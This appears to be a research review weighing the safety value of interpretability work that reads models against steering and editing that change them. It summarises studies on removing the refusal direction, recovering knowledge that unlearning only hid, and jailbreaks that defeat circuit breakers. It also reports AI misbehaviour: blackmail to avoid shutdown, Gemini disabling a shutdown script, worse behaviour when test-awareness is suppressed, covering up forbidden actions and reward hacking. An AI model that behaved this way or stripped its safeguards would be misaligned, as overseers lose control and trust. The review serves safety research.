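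The researchers then tested how well Claude Opus 4.7 could predict such effects without intervening. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Opus to rank the candidates in each. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, little better than guessing. When it could also see which later features each candidate influenced, the score improved to 0.381, and adding the words each candidate promoted improved it to 0.355. Better reading can therefore replace some interventions, at least in this small test, but the researchers needed interventions to know the right answers.

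In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) go further and treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability. They argue that if a feature is supposed to represent Paris, increasing it should make the model mention Paris more. They tested probes, sparse autoencoders and two methods that translate activations into likely words. All four allowed some control, but how well they worked varied between features and models. Probes did worse than the word-based methods on simple concepts, probably because the probes had learned misleading correlations.

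Even researchers who want to describe the parts of an unmodified model depend on switching parts off. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at each step. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which gave them much more reason to believe that the strong activations were the ones that mattered, so they could concentrate on describing those. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

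The methodological claim therefore holds for anyone who wants to explain a model. It is less convincing for monitoring, because a monitor can work even if nobody knows whether the model uses the signal the monitor detects. Google DeepMind measured its probes' errors on labeled prompts without having to steer Gemini. A correlation may fail on new inputs, as it did when Schwarz's probes responded to dangerous topics instead of harmful requests. But Schwarz discovered this with better test data, without changing anything inside the models.

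An experiment that changes a model is also usually far from being a tool for changing models. For example, learning that one feature affects an answer about grass doesn't give anyone a reliable way to control a chatbot. Refusal was an unfortunate exception, because the experiment showing that a direction mattered for refusal used almost the same operation that people later used to remove safeguards.

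### Do auditors need steering?

Steering is most useful to an auditor when a model can tell that it is being tested, and reading the model's activations can reveal when this happens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

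An auditor who learns this still doesn't know what the model would do if it thought the situation was real. One way to find out is to suppress the model's awareness of the test and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Neurons for Desperation*, a blog post that gives a secondhand account of an Anthropic researcher's remarks, describes the same kind of experiment. The researcher's team found neurons inside Claude that respond when a scenario looks like an evaluation, and Claude behaved worse when the team turned them off. Claude might have behaved well only because it recognized the test, or turning off the neurons might have damaged its judgment in some other way. Repeating the test with random changes of the same size, as Harabor and colleagues did for their probe direction, would help distinguish these explanations.

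Auditors could avoid steering by building more realistic tests, but this gets harder as models get better at noticing small signs of artificiality.

Steering can also show auditors what to monitor. Anthropic used a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. Haiku usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers steered it with several features related to desperation, and only one made it commit blackmail. That feature's connections suggested that it represents acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern only discussing it. A monitor that tracked every desperation feature would raise alarms about sad stories, so knowing which one led to blackmail helps researchers build a better monitor. The experiment also reveals a way to make the model more dangerous, although outsiders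 can't use it without access to Haiku's activations.

### Neurons that detect and steer

Two studies published in November 2026 by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program provide the best evidence that reading a model is hard to separate from changing it. The studies examined individual neurons, which are small units inside a model's layers. Each neuron computes a number, a, from its input and adds a × v to the activation, where v is a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. Someone can therefore monitor the model by reading a or steer it by adding more of v.

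Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons for both monitoring and steering open-weight models, without training any new tools. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The same kind of neuron steered models about as well as trained methods. Anyone who selects neurons for a monitor this way therefore also gets usable steering vectors without extra work.

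A researcher who looks only at what activates a neuron can misread it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The obvious connection is in what the neuron adds to the activation, which pushes the model toward the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. To read this neuron correctly, a researcher has to know how it changes the model's output, which is also what an attacker would want to know.

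The researchers also tested whether neuron readings help an auditor. According to a Chinese news report on the two studies, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviors, three times each with each set of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviors identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs and steering | 61% |
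| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Letting the auditor steer along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most added 21 percentage points. This is more encouraging for steering than the results from AuditBench, where one form of steering made the auditor worse. Neuron readings added another 14 points. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in the model's output, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. No auditor had the readings without steering, so we can't tell from this experiment whether steering would still help an auditor that already had the readings.

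The studies' most troubling result concerns unlearning, or training a model to forget dangerous knowledge such as how to hack into computers. Developers often check unlearning with a multiple-choice test. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, the expected score from guessing among four answers. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

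Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Some methods acted like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity disrupting the model's calculations. Others seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the end. 新智元 reports that for two methods, removing a single direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few of the models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

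Developers can learn from this that a safeguard doesn't work, but attackers can also learn how to get around it. It is hard to see how anyone could have published the flaw in useful detail without revealing much of the workaround. Still, attackers may not gain much. Returning neurons to their earlier state requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that copy can use it instead. Fine-tuning was also already an effective way to recover unlearned knowledge. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other supposedly forgotten facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

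### Evidence that the two come apart

Understanding a model does not always lead to control over it, because finding where a model stores a fact may not show where to edit it. The ROME paper had used activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact, and argued that these were the layers to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this argument in 2023 and found that how much a layer mattered, according to patching, did not predict how well an edit at that layer worked. Bhalla and colleagues cite this work as evidence that patching has limited practical use for editing. One plausible explanation is that all the layers add to the same list of numbers, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributed.

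A precise edit can be difficult even when researchers know which neurons are involved. For 15 of the 18 facts in the neuron studies, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact. When they interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges.

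AxBench gives broader evidence, because Wu and colleagues compared the same methods at both detection and steering. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer tested. The detection tests included difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a low score on any one of them counts heavily. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero.

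In AxBench, methods that use activations, such as the difference of averages, were best at detecting concepts. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. This suggests that publishing a good detector often gives attackers a worse steering method than they already have. But the concepts in AxBench were mostly ordinary topics, so the ranking can't be extended to requests that a model refuses. Prompting is much less effective on those requests, which is why people wanted to remove the refusal direction.

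AxBench also contains evidence against a clean separation between reading a model and changing it. Wu and colleagues trained a new kind of vector on detection and steering together, and it was competitive at both. The gap between detection and steering may therefore depend largely on how people train their tools.

Later work on the same benchmark supports the same conclusion. Jørgensen and Hansen thought that sparse autoencoders had steered badly partly because their features had inaccurate labels. They relabeled the features by matching them to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With the new labels, steering worked almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning, though still worse than prompting. So a better way to read the features also made it easier to steer with them. The labels don't explain all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and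 Hansen also kept only features that seemed likely to influence the output and chose the best strength for each one, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features.

Reading is most clearly separate from changing in detectors that don't use a direction for any concept, such as the Mahalanobis distance. At most, an attacker could use its statistics to move an unusual activation back toward the average, which might help avoid an alarm. The separation is less clear in the system of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which mainly produces text descriptions of activations. Its second half turns text back into activations, so someone could perhaps write a description and use the resulting activation to steer the model.

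Even a detector that doesn't provide a direction can help people change a model by other means. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* points out that a developer who could reliably detect whether a network had learned a concept could fine-tune it much faster. The developer would only have to train until the detector gave the desired result.

### Sharing knowledge without sharing the work

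Knowledge about a model is hard to restrict to one purpose. The finding that refusal depends largely on one direction, for example, can help people remove refusal as well as study it, whatever the researchers intended. But most people can't use a finding until someone turns it into a working tool, and much of the work of building a tool to read a model differs from the work of building one to change it.

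Much of the effort in steering goes into finding a strength that changes the model's behavior without ruining the text. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 responses per feature, 20 at each of 20 strengths. Bhalla and colleagues note that the strength has to be tuned for every method and model. A company that builds a monitor has other problems, such as collecting realistic attacks, finding harmless requests that resemble them, and keeping false alarms low. Google DeepMind's way of averaging probe scores, for example, doesn't help someone who wants the model to comply with an attack.

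Datasets are easier to reuse, because the same set of harmful and harmless requests can train a probe or produce a steering vector. They can also be cheap to make. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, and a language model wrote each one for less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost less than a cent. Refusing to fund steering data for simple concepts therefore provides almost no protection.

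Software can make more of a difference than the research it builds on. The number of new altered models jumped only after someone released a program that automated the removal of the refusal direction. A funder of the original research would have had no obligation to support that program, though other people were free to write it.

It therefore seems more practical to classify projects by their intended output than by whether they change a model. An audit that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested is a defensive project, even though it uses steering. Simple steering may be enough for many audits, so a funder can support them without also funding better general-purpose steering methods, although neglecting those methods could itself hurt defenders.

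None of this answers Bushnaq's worry about developers, who would not need anyone else's software. If researchers ever understood language models well enough to write one by hand, a developer's own engineers could use that understanding to build a more powerful model. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that such a breakthrough might produce models that are easier to interpret as well as more efficient, which could be safer than progress by trial and error. But they also expect that developers would soon modify the new designs by trial and error, making the models harder to interpret again.

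## Would neglecting steering and editing slow defenders more than attackers?

If safety researchers stopped working on steering and editing, companies, academics and hobbyists would continue, so attackers and defenders would both still get better methods, but later. Neglecting this work therefore makes sense for safety researchers and their funders only if the delay hurts attackers more than defenders, or if the researchers can do something more useful with their time.

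### A toy model of the delay

Suppose a single number measures how mature write-side methods are. It starts at zero and rises by 3 a year if safety researchers take part, or by 2 if they don't. Attackers can use the methods at maturity 3, because they can tolerate a damaged model and keep trying until something works. Defenders need 8, because a company can't release a change that fails on some inputs or makes the model worse at other tasks. All the numbers in this model are invented.

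If the safety researchers contribute, attackers wait 3/3 = 1 year for usable methods and defenders wait 8/3, or about 2.67 years. If the researchers abstain, attackers wait 1.5 years and defenders wait 4. Abstaining therefore delays attackers by half a year and defenders by 1.33 years, and it lengthens the period in which only attackers have usable methods from 1.67 years to 2.5.

More generally, someone who needs maturity M, when the methods have already reached maturity m, is delayed by

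(M − m) × (1/v₀ − 1/v₁)

years, where v₁ is the yearly progress with safety researchers and v₀ the progress without them. The second factor is 1/6 in this example and is the same for both sides, so whoever has further to go always loses more time.

A longer delay isn't always a more costly one. Let a be the harm attackers would do with the methods in a year, and b the harm defenders would prevent with them in a year. Abstention avoids 0.5a and gives up 1.33b, so it pays only if a is more than 2.67 times b. Other assumptions give other results:

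| Assumption | Attackers' delay (years) | Defenders' delay (years) | Abstention pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.5 | 1.33 | a > 2.67b |
| Methods have already reached maturity 2 | 0.17 | 1 | a > 6b |
| Methods have already reached maturity 4 | 0 | 0.67 | never |
| Attackers need 8 and defenders need 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 | a > 0.375b |
| Progress without safety researchers is 2.8 | 0.07 | 0.19 | a > 2.67b |

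Abstention works best before attackers have what they need. It is too late to stop attackers from removing refusals, because people have already shared thousands of altered models and attackers could fine-tune models anyway. For attacks that demand more precision, such as planting a false story that stays consistent under questioning, attackers may still be far from having what they need, and the fourth row could apply.

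Whether defenders meet a deadline can matter more than the average harm from a year's delay. If a dangerous model arrives after three years, defenders in the original example are ready four months early if safety researchers take part, and a year late if they don't. If it arrives after two years or after five, abstaining doesn't change whether defenders are ready in time.

So far the model ignores what the researchers would do instead. Suppose they move to a read-side project, a monitor that needs six more units of progress. The monitor's current team makes 2 units a year, and the newcomers raise that to 3, so the monitor arrives after two years instead of three. If it prevents harm r each year, abstention now pays when

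0.5a + r > 1.33b

If a and b are equal, r has to be at least 83% of b. If attackers have other ways to do the same things, a is close to zero and r has to be a third larger than b. But in the last row of the table, where other people would do nearly all the work anyway, r has to be only 19% of b even if a is zero. In this model, a good reason to leave steering and editing is that somebody else will do the work, and slowing attackers down adds little to the case for leaving.

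### What defenders have gained so far

The best-known defensive use of these ideas is the circuit breaker, the technique behind the Cygnet models. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing. A circuit breaker instead tries to disrupt the internal processing that leads to harmful text, whatever prompt set it off. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the model and trained another. On harmful text, they penalized the trained model by

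max(0, cos(h₀, h′))

where h₀ is the frozen model's activation, h′ is the trained model's, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If h₀ is (3, 4), an activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and a high penalty, while (4, −3) is at right angles to h₀ and has no penalty. On ordinary text, they penalized any distance between h₀ and h′, so that the model would otherwise stay the same.

They tested the result with ten kinds of prompts and attacks, some of which used white-box access. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores for general conversation dropped by less than 1%.

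Latent adversarial training makes steering part of the training itself. At each step, a program searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimize

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h + δ)

where ε limits the size of the change. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), researchers who later worked on AuditBench used this to make models harder to jailbreak. They also removed backdoors without knowing the triggers, which is the position a defender is usually in.

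The refusal direction has a defensive use of the same kind. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction during training so that the model learned to refuse without depending on it. This made three models more resistant to a range of attacks, and took much less computing power than earlier forms of adversarial training. If safety researchers had not studied the refusal direction, this defense would probably have come later too.

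These defenses have not held up as well as the first tests suggested. Schwinn and Geisler showed in 2024 that a few simple changes to one white-box attack raised its success rate against circuit breakers to 100%. The attack alters the numbers that represent the input, so someone who has downloaded the model can use it but a chatbot user cannot. Text alone can also be enough. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people spread their requests over several messages to test defenses including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against some defenses that automated attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. Developers of hosted models can still use such methods as one layer among several, but these results fit the toy model's assumption that defenders need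 more mature methods than attackers do.

Defenders have also used steering to keep unwanted traits from developing during training. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, a language model wrote questions that might bring the trait out and pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful. The trait's vector was the difference between the studied model's average activations under the two kinds of instructions.

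The researchers then fine-tuned the models on data that was likely to make them worse, including flawed medical advice and wrong answers to math problems. How far a model's activations moved along a trait's vector predicted how strongly it showed that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. To prevent the change, the researchers added the vector for the bad trait during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data. This method did less damage to the models' general abilities than steering against the trait after training.

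A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, switches off unwanted directions during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used it on models that were learning to write insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations too. The method cut misaligned answers by about a factor of ten, and the models still learned the coding task. Both methods are limited because a developer has to recognize the unwanted trait or direction before acting on it.

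Editing has helped defenders less than steering has. Its most obvious use for safety is to delete dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than delete it, which is discouraging, although many of those methods are forms of training rather than editing. More precise editing may do better. PISCES, a method covered in the survey by Barez and colleagues, finds the features that represent a concept and removes them from the weights. Its developers reported in 2025 that it could reduce a model's accuracy on questions about a concept to 7.7%, and that it harmed related knowledge less than earlier methods did.

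### Would ordinary training do as well?

These benefits support write-side research only to the extent that defenders couldn't get them in other ways, and the obvious alternative is more of the usual training.

Zou, Phan and colleagues compared a model with circuit breakers to a related Mistral model that had been through ordinary adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on prompts designed to defeat it. On average, 31.7% of attacks on the adversarially trained model still succeeded. It scored 6.0 out of 10 for conversation, while the model with circuit breakers scored 7.5. The two models had different starting points, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Working on the model's internals seems to have helped against jailbreaks in 2024, although determined attackers later got through.

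Preventive steering has a closer competitor in inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues told the model to show the bad trait during training, for example by instructing it to be malicious, and left the instruction out afterwards. This also kept models trained on insecure code from becoming broadly misaligned. The instruction serves roughly the same purpose as the steering vector, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can use it without looking at activations.

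Ordinary training has also become easier to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods. An agent took on one failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks. It searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks while mostly preserving its abilities. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied, and continued to work on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods proposed by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not help.

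For failures that a benchmark can measure, this leaves human steering specialists with less to add than in 2024. If people can produce a failure on demand and recognize it, they can usually train against it. Steering and editing are more valuable when either condition isn't met.

A small experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) shows how training data can lead a classifier to learn the wrong thing. The classifier was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. It mostly learned to detect gender, and identified professions correctly only about 62% of the time on balanced data. The researchers examined the features it relied on and switched off those that concerned gender, which raised its accuracy to about 88%. Further training raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier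 trained on balanced data. The method did not require any biographies of male nurses. Those would be easy to find in practice, but some data can't be collected, such as examples of what a model does when it is certain that no one is watching.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's auditors used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to about 8%. More training would not have revealed this behavior, and training the model on the same tests might have made it better at recognizing them.

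Defenders can sometimes combine reading with ordinary training and skip steering. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes the data and code behind its models, described how Goodfire had traced a model's unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Goodfire could then test targeted fixes without losing the broader improvements from that training.

### What laboratories are working on

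The leading laboratories' priorities are some evidence of what defenders need, because their safety teams have full access to the most capable models and have to deal with the problems that come up. But these teams also choose work that suits their skills, and they look only a year or two ahead.

Google DeepMind's team uses steering as a basic tool. In December 2025 it advised other researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more complicated. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. The team is sure that there are better ways to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, but doesn't know what they are. It also describes a case where it didn't need access to a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about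 to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Anthropic's priorities lean more toward reading. Besides monitoring and investigations, Lindsey wants to anticipate how training will shape future models, and expects most of the work to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Monitoring has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Incidents that need investigating include cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators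 have to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which mainly requires better reading, though steering can help test the answer.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations, including Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of Goodfire's role, which is to analyze models' internals in order to monitor, debug and align training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. That would be a weakness in an independent assessment, but it makes the agreement better evidence of what OpenAI's researchers want. They appear to want someone to tell them what is going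 wrong during training so that they can change the training themselves.

These priorities suggest that defenders need a lot of reading and a modest amount of fairly simple steering. The toy model's threshold of 8 is therefore too high for some defensive uses. The steering available in 2025 was already good enough to improve the audit of Sonnet 4.5.

Moving people from steering to reading may not always be worthwhile. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, an ambitious method for reading models, and now thinks it made significant tactical errors. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. When the team later tried practical tasks, probes built on the autoencoders' features mostly generalized no better than ordinary probes. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering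 things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that reverse engineering already occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Adding 20 former steering researchers would increase that by 10–20% but probably speed up progress by less, because the most promising projects already have staff. The same 20 people might do more for defenders in a neglected area, such as finding realistic test cases for monitors. One commenter on the team's post worried that researchers who choose only projects with a visible payoff would never make the important discoveries. The team conceded that this might be true and thought some of the field should continue open-ended work. A verification project that pays off in ten years would look bad by the standards of all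 three laboratories.

### Who would develop steering anyway?

Companies have commercial reasons to control what their models do. A developer that could fix an unwanted behavior without retraining a large model would save money, whether or not the behavior was dangerous. In 2024, Goodfire began letting customers adjust a model's features, and it now sells a platform for language models, life sciences and robotics. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers were still studying which features steer a model's behavior.

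But commercial demand for steering may be weaker than this suggests, because most customers can get what they want by prompting, which also beat steering in AxBench. Goodfire's recent success owes at least as much to reading models as to steering them. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a higher score, and that are fast enough to use in real time.

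So companies would also pay for much of the read-side work that safety researchers might move to. This lowers r as well as the loss from leaving steering. Verification of large models and outside audits probably have fewer commercial sponsors than probes do, and would gain more from extra people.

The toy model also assumes that attackers' and defenders' uses advance at the same speed, which is unlikely. Hobbyists already compete to remove refusals cheaply, and would continue without help from safety researchers. Fewer people outside the safety field have reason to study how to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Suppose that, without safety researchers, progress on attackers' uses slowed only from 3 units a year to 2.8, while progress on defenders' uses fell to 1.5. Abstaining would then delay attackers by less than a month and defenders by 2.67 years.

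A funder who wants more people working on monitoring or verification should therefore take them from projects that others would soon duplicate, such as making general-purpose steering slightly stronger or more efficient. Cutting research on steering for audits, or on preventing traits that ordinary training can't address, would be a worse choice, because few others would do that research and attackers who can already remove a model's refusals have little use for the results.

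## How does the ranking change with the adversary?

The case against steering and editing mostly concerns people who download a model and want it to comply with harmful requests. They have gained more from the refusal direction than from any published detector, so against them it makes some sense to favor methods that read a model over methods that change it. But a developer racing to build more powerful models already decides what its own models refuse, so an easier way to remove refusals would hardly help it. An explanation of how models learn could help that developer a lot, even if the researchers who found the explanation only wanted to read the model.

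### An architecture inspired by induction heads

Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention, which compares every token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead updates a running summary with each token, so its computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. In 2022, such models still predicted language worse than transformers did.

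Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason using Anthropic's work on induction heads. Anthropic's researchers had argued that these heads, which find and continue earlier patterns, account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues tested this skill by giving small models a sequence of symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to recall which symbol followed it the first time. A transformer scored 100%, while two state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%.

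The researchers concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens with each other. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% too. H3 also did better than the older state space models on ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer of about the same size. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6, and a larger hybrid wrote text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

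Interpretability deserves credit for only part of this. Adding two attention layers to one of the older state space models lowered its perplexity to 19.8, so the new layer improved the hybrid by only 0.2. The speed comes mainly from the running summary, which state space models already had. A second test, which other researchers had used since 2016, also revealed the weakness, though less clearly. Anthropic's finding probably helped most with the diagnosis, and the best measure of that help is the fall in perplexity from about 24 to 21.

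The paper on Hyena, a later design that built on H3, also credited research on the mechanisms of transformers, including Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, the kind of work that had worried Nanda least. Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 project, later co-developed Mamba, a better-known state space model. Barez and colleagues note that models like Mamba raise questions that earlier interpretability research on transformers didn't address, such as how the running summary stores information. So this externality may have hurt defenders both by giving developers more efficient designs and by making existing interpretability tools a worse fit for those designs.

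### Exploring models or studying their values

In a 2023 discussion of H3, the safety researcher Garrett Baker argued that interpretability as a whole seemed to do more harm than good. Alignment researchers and capabilities developers can both use an advance, but Baker expected the developers to benefit more because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it. People often defended the field by saying it had hardly ever improved capabilities, but Baker replied that it had produced just as few alignment methods.

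Baker compared Anthropic's research on how transformers work in general with a smaller team's research on models' values. Every paper Baker knew of that used interpretability to improve capabilities relied on Anthropic's work. The smaller team developed a form of activation steering, the only new alignment method that Baker could trace to interpretability. If capability improvements are easier to find, people who explore without a target will mostly find those. Baker therefore recommended studying models' values, or something else directly relevant to alignment. This comparison almost reverses the proposal to favor reading, because the harmful example is a read-side result and the good one is steering.

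One critic replied that it is unfair to judge exploratory researchers by how few specific problems they have solved, because they are after a deep general understanding. Another doubted that developers gain more just because their goal is easier. Suppose that any one approach to a goal works 20% of the time, independently of the others. With ten approaches, the chance of success is already 89%, and an eleventh adds only 2 percentage points. With one approach, a second adds 16 points. This is a good objection if each side has to succeed only once, but developers can combine improvements, so an eleventh way to make training cheaper may be worth nearly as much as the first.

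Nanda thought that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous in this way. He put a very high value on building a thriving academic field, enough to outweigh some capability externalities. He also thought it would be good if capabilities researchers switched to interpretability, since their old work might well have advanced capabilities as much and would have helped alignment less. He told junior researchers to worry less, because a first project is unlikely to have any effect, good or bad.

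The targeted research Baker wanted is a reasonable way to limit capability externalities, but it can make misuse easier. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction targeted one behavior that matters for safety. Developers gained little from it that would make their models more powerful, but people who wanted uncensored models gained a convenient tool. Research on induction heads had the opposite effect. It helped people design architectures and is of no obvious use to someone who wants help with a weapon.

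In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But Soares expected that researchers would find serious capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, and that they would need to start working in private before then. They could still share results within a network of people from different organizations who had committed not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares thought keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important.

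This argument depends on the order of discoveries, which nobody knows. Induction heads fit the prediction on a small scale, because they informed a new architecture in the same year Anthropic published its work on them. One commenter objected that interpretability might advance through thousands of small improvements to shared software instead of one big insight, in which case secrecy would do far more harm. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models.

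Another commenter suggested that as models became more expensive, developers could afford less trial and error and would turn to interpretability for ideas. That would weaken Hobbhahn's argument that developers need interpretability less than defenders do. Goodfire makes a similar point, comparing training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket. But AI agents can now run many small training experiments with little human labor, which makes trial and error more attractive again.

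### Capability gains in 2026

In 2023, Nanda judged that the field was far from dangerous. Goodfire's researchers have since shown that probes can make training much cheaper. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false. The model then reconsiders the claims flagged as likely false and can keep, withdraw or correct them. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common.

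The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model on its own. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the model did not become generally more capable.

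The cost is more likely to interest a developer. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800. The researchers estimated that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the facts with web searches would have cost about $344,000, although they did use Gemini to label the probes' training data. The probes also judged corrections better than the model itself did. When the researchers generated 256 corrections for each false claim, letting the probes choose one gave a success rate almost 15 percentage points higher than letting the model grade them in words. A developer could try the same approach on other tasks where good work is expensive to check. Prasad and colleagues suggest reducing sycophancy, which would also help defenders, and making code less verbose.

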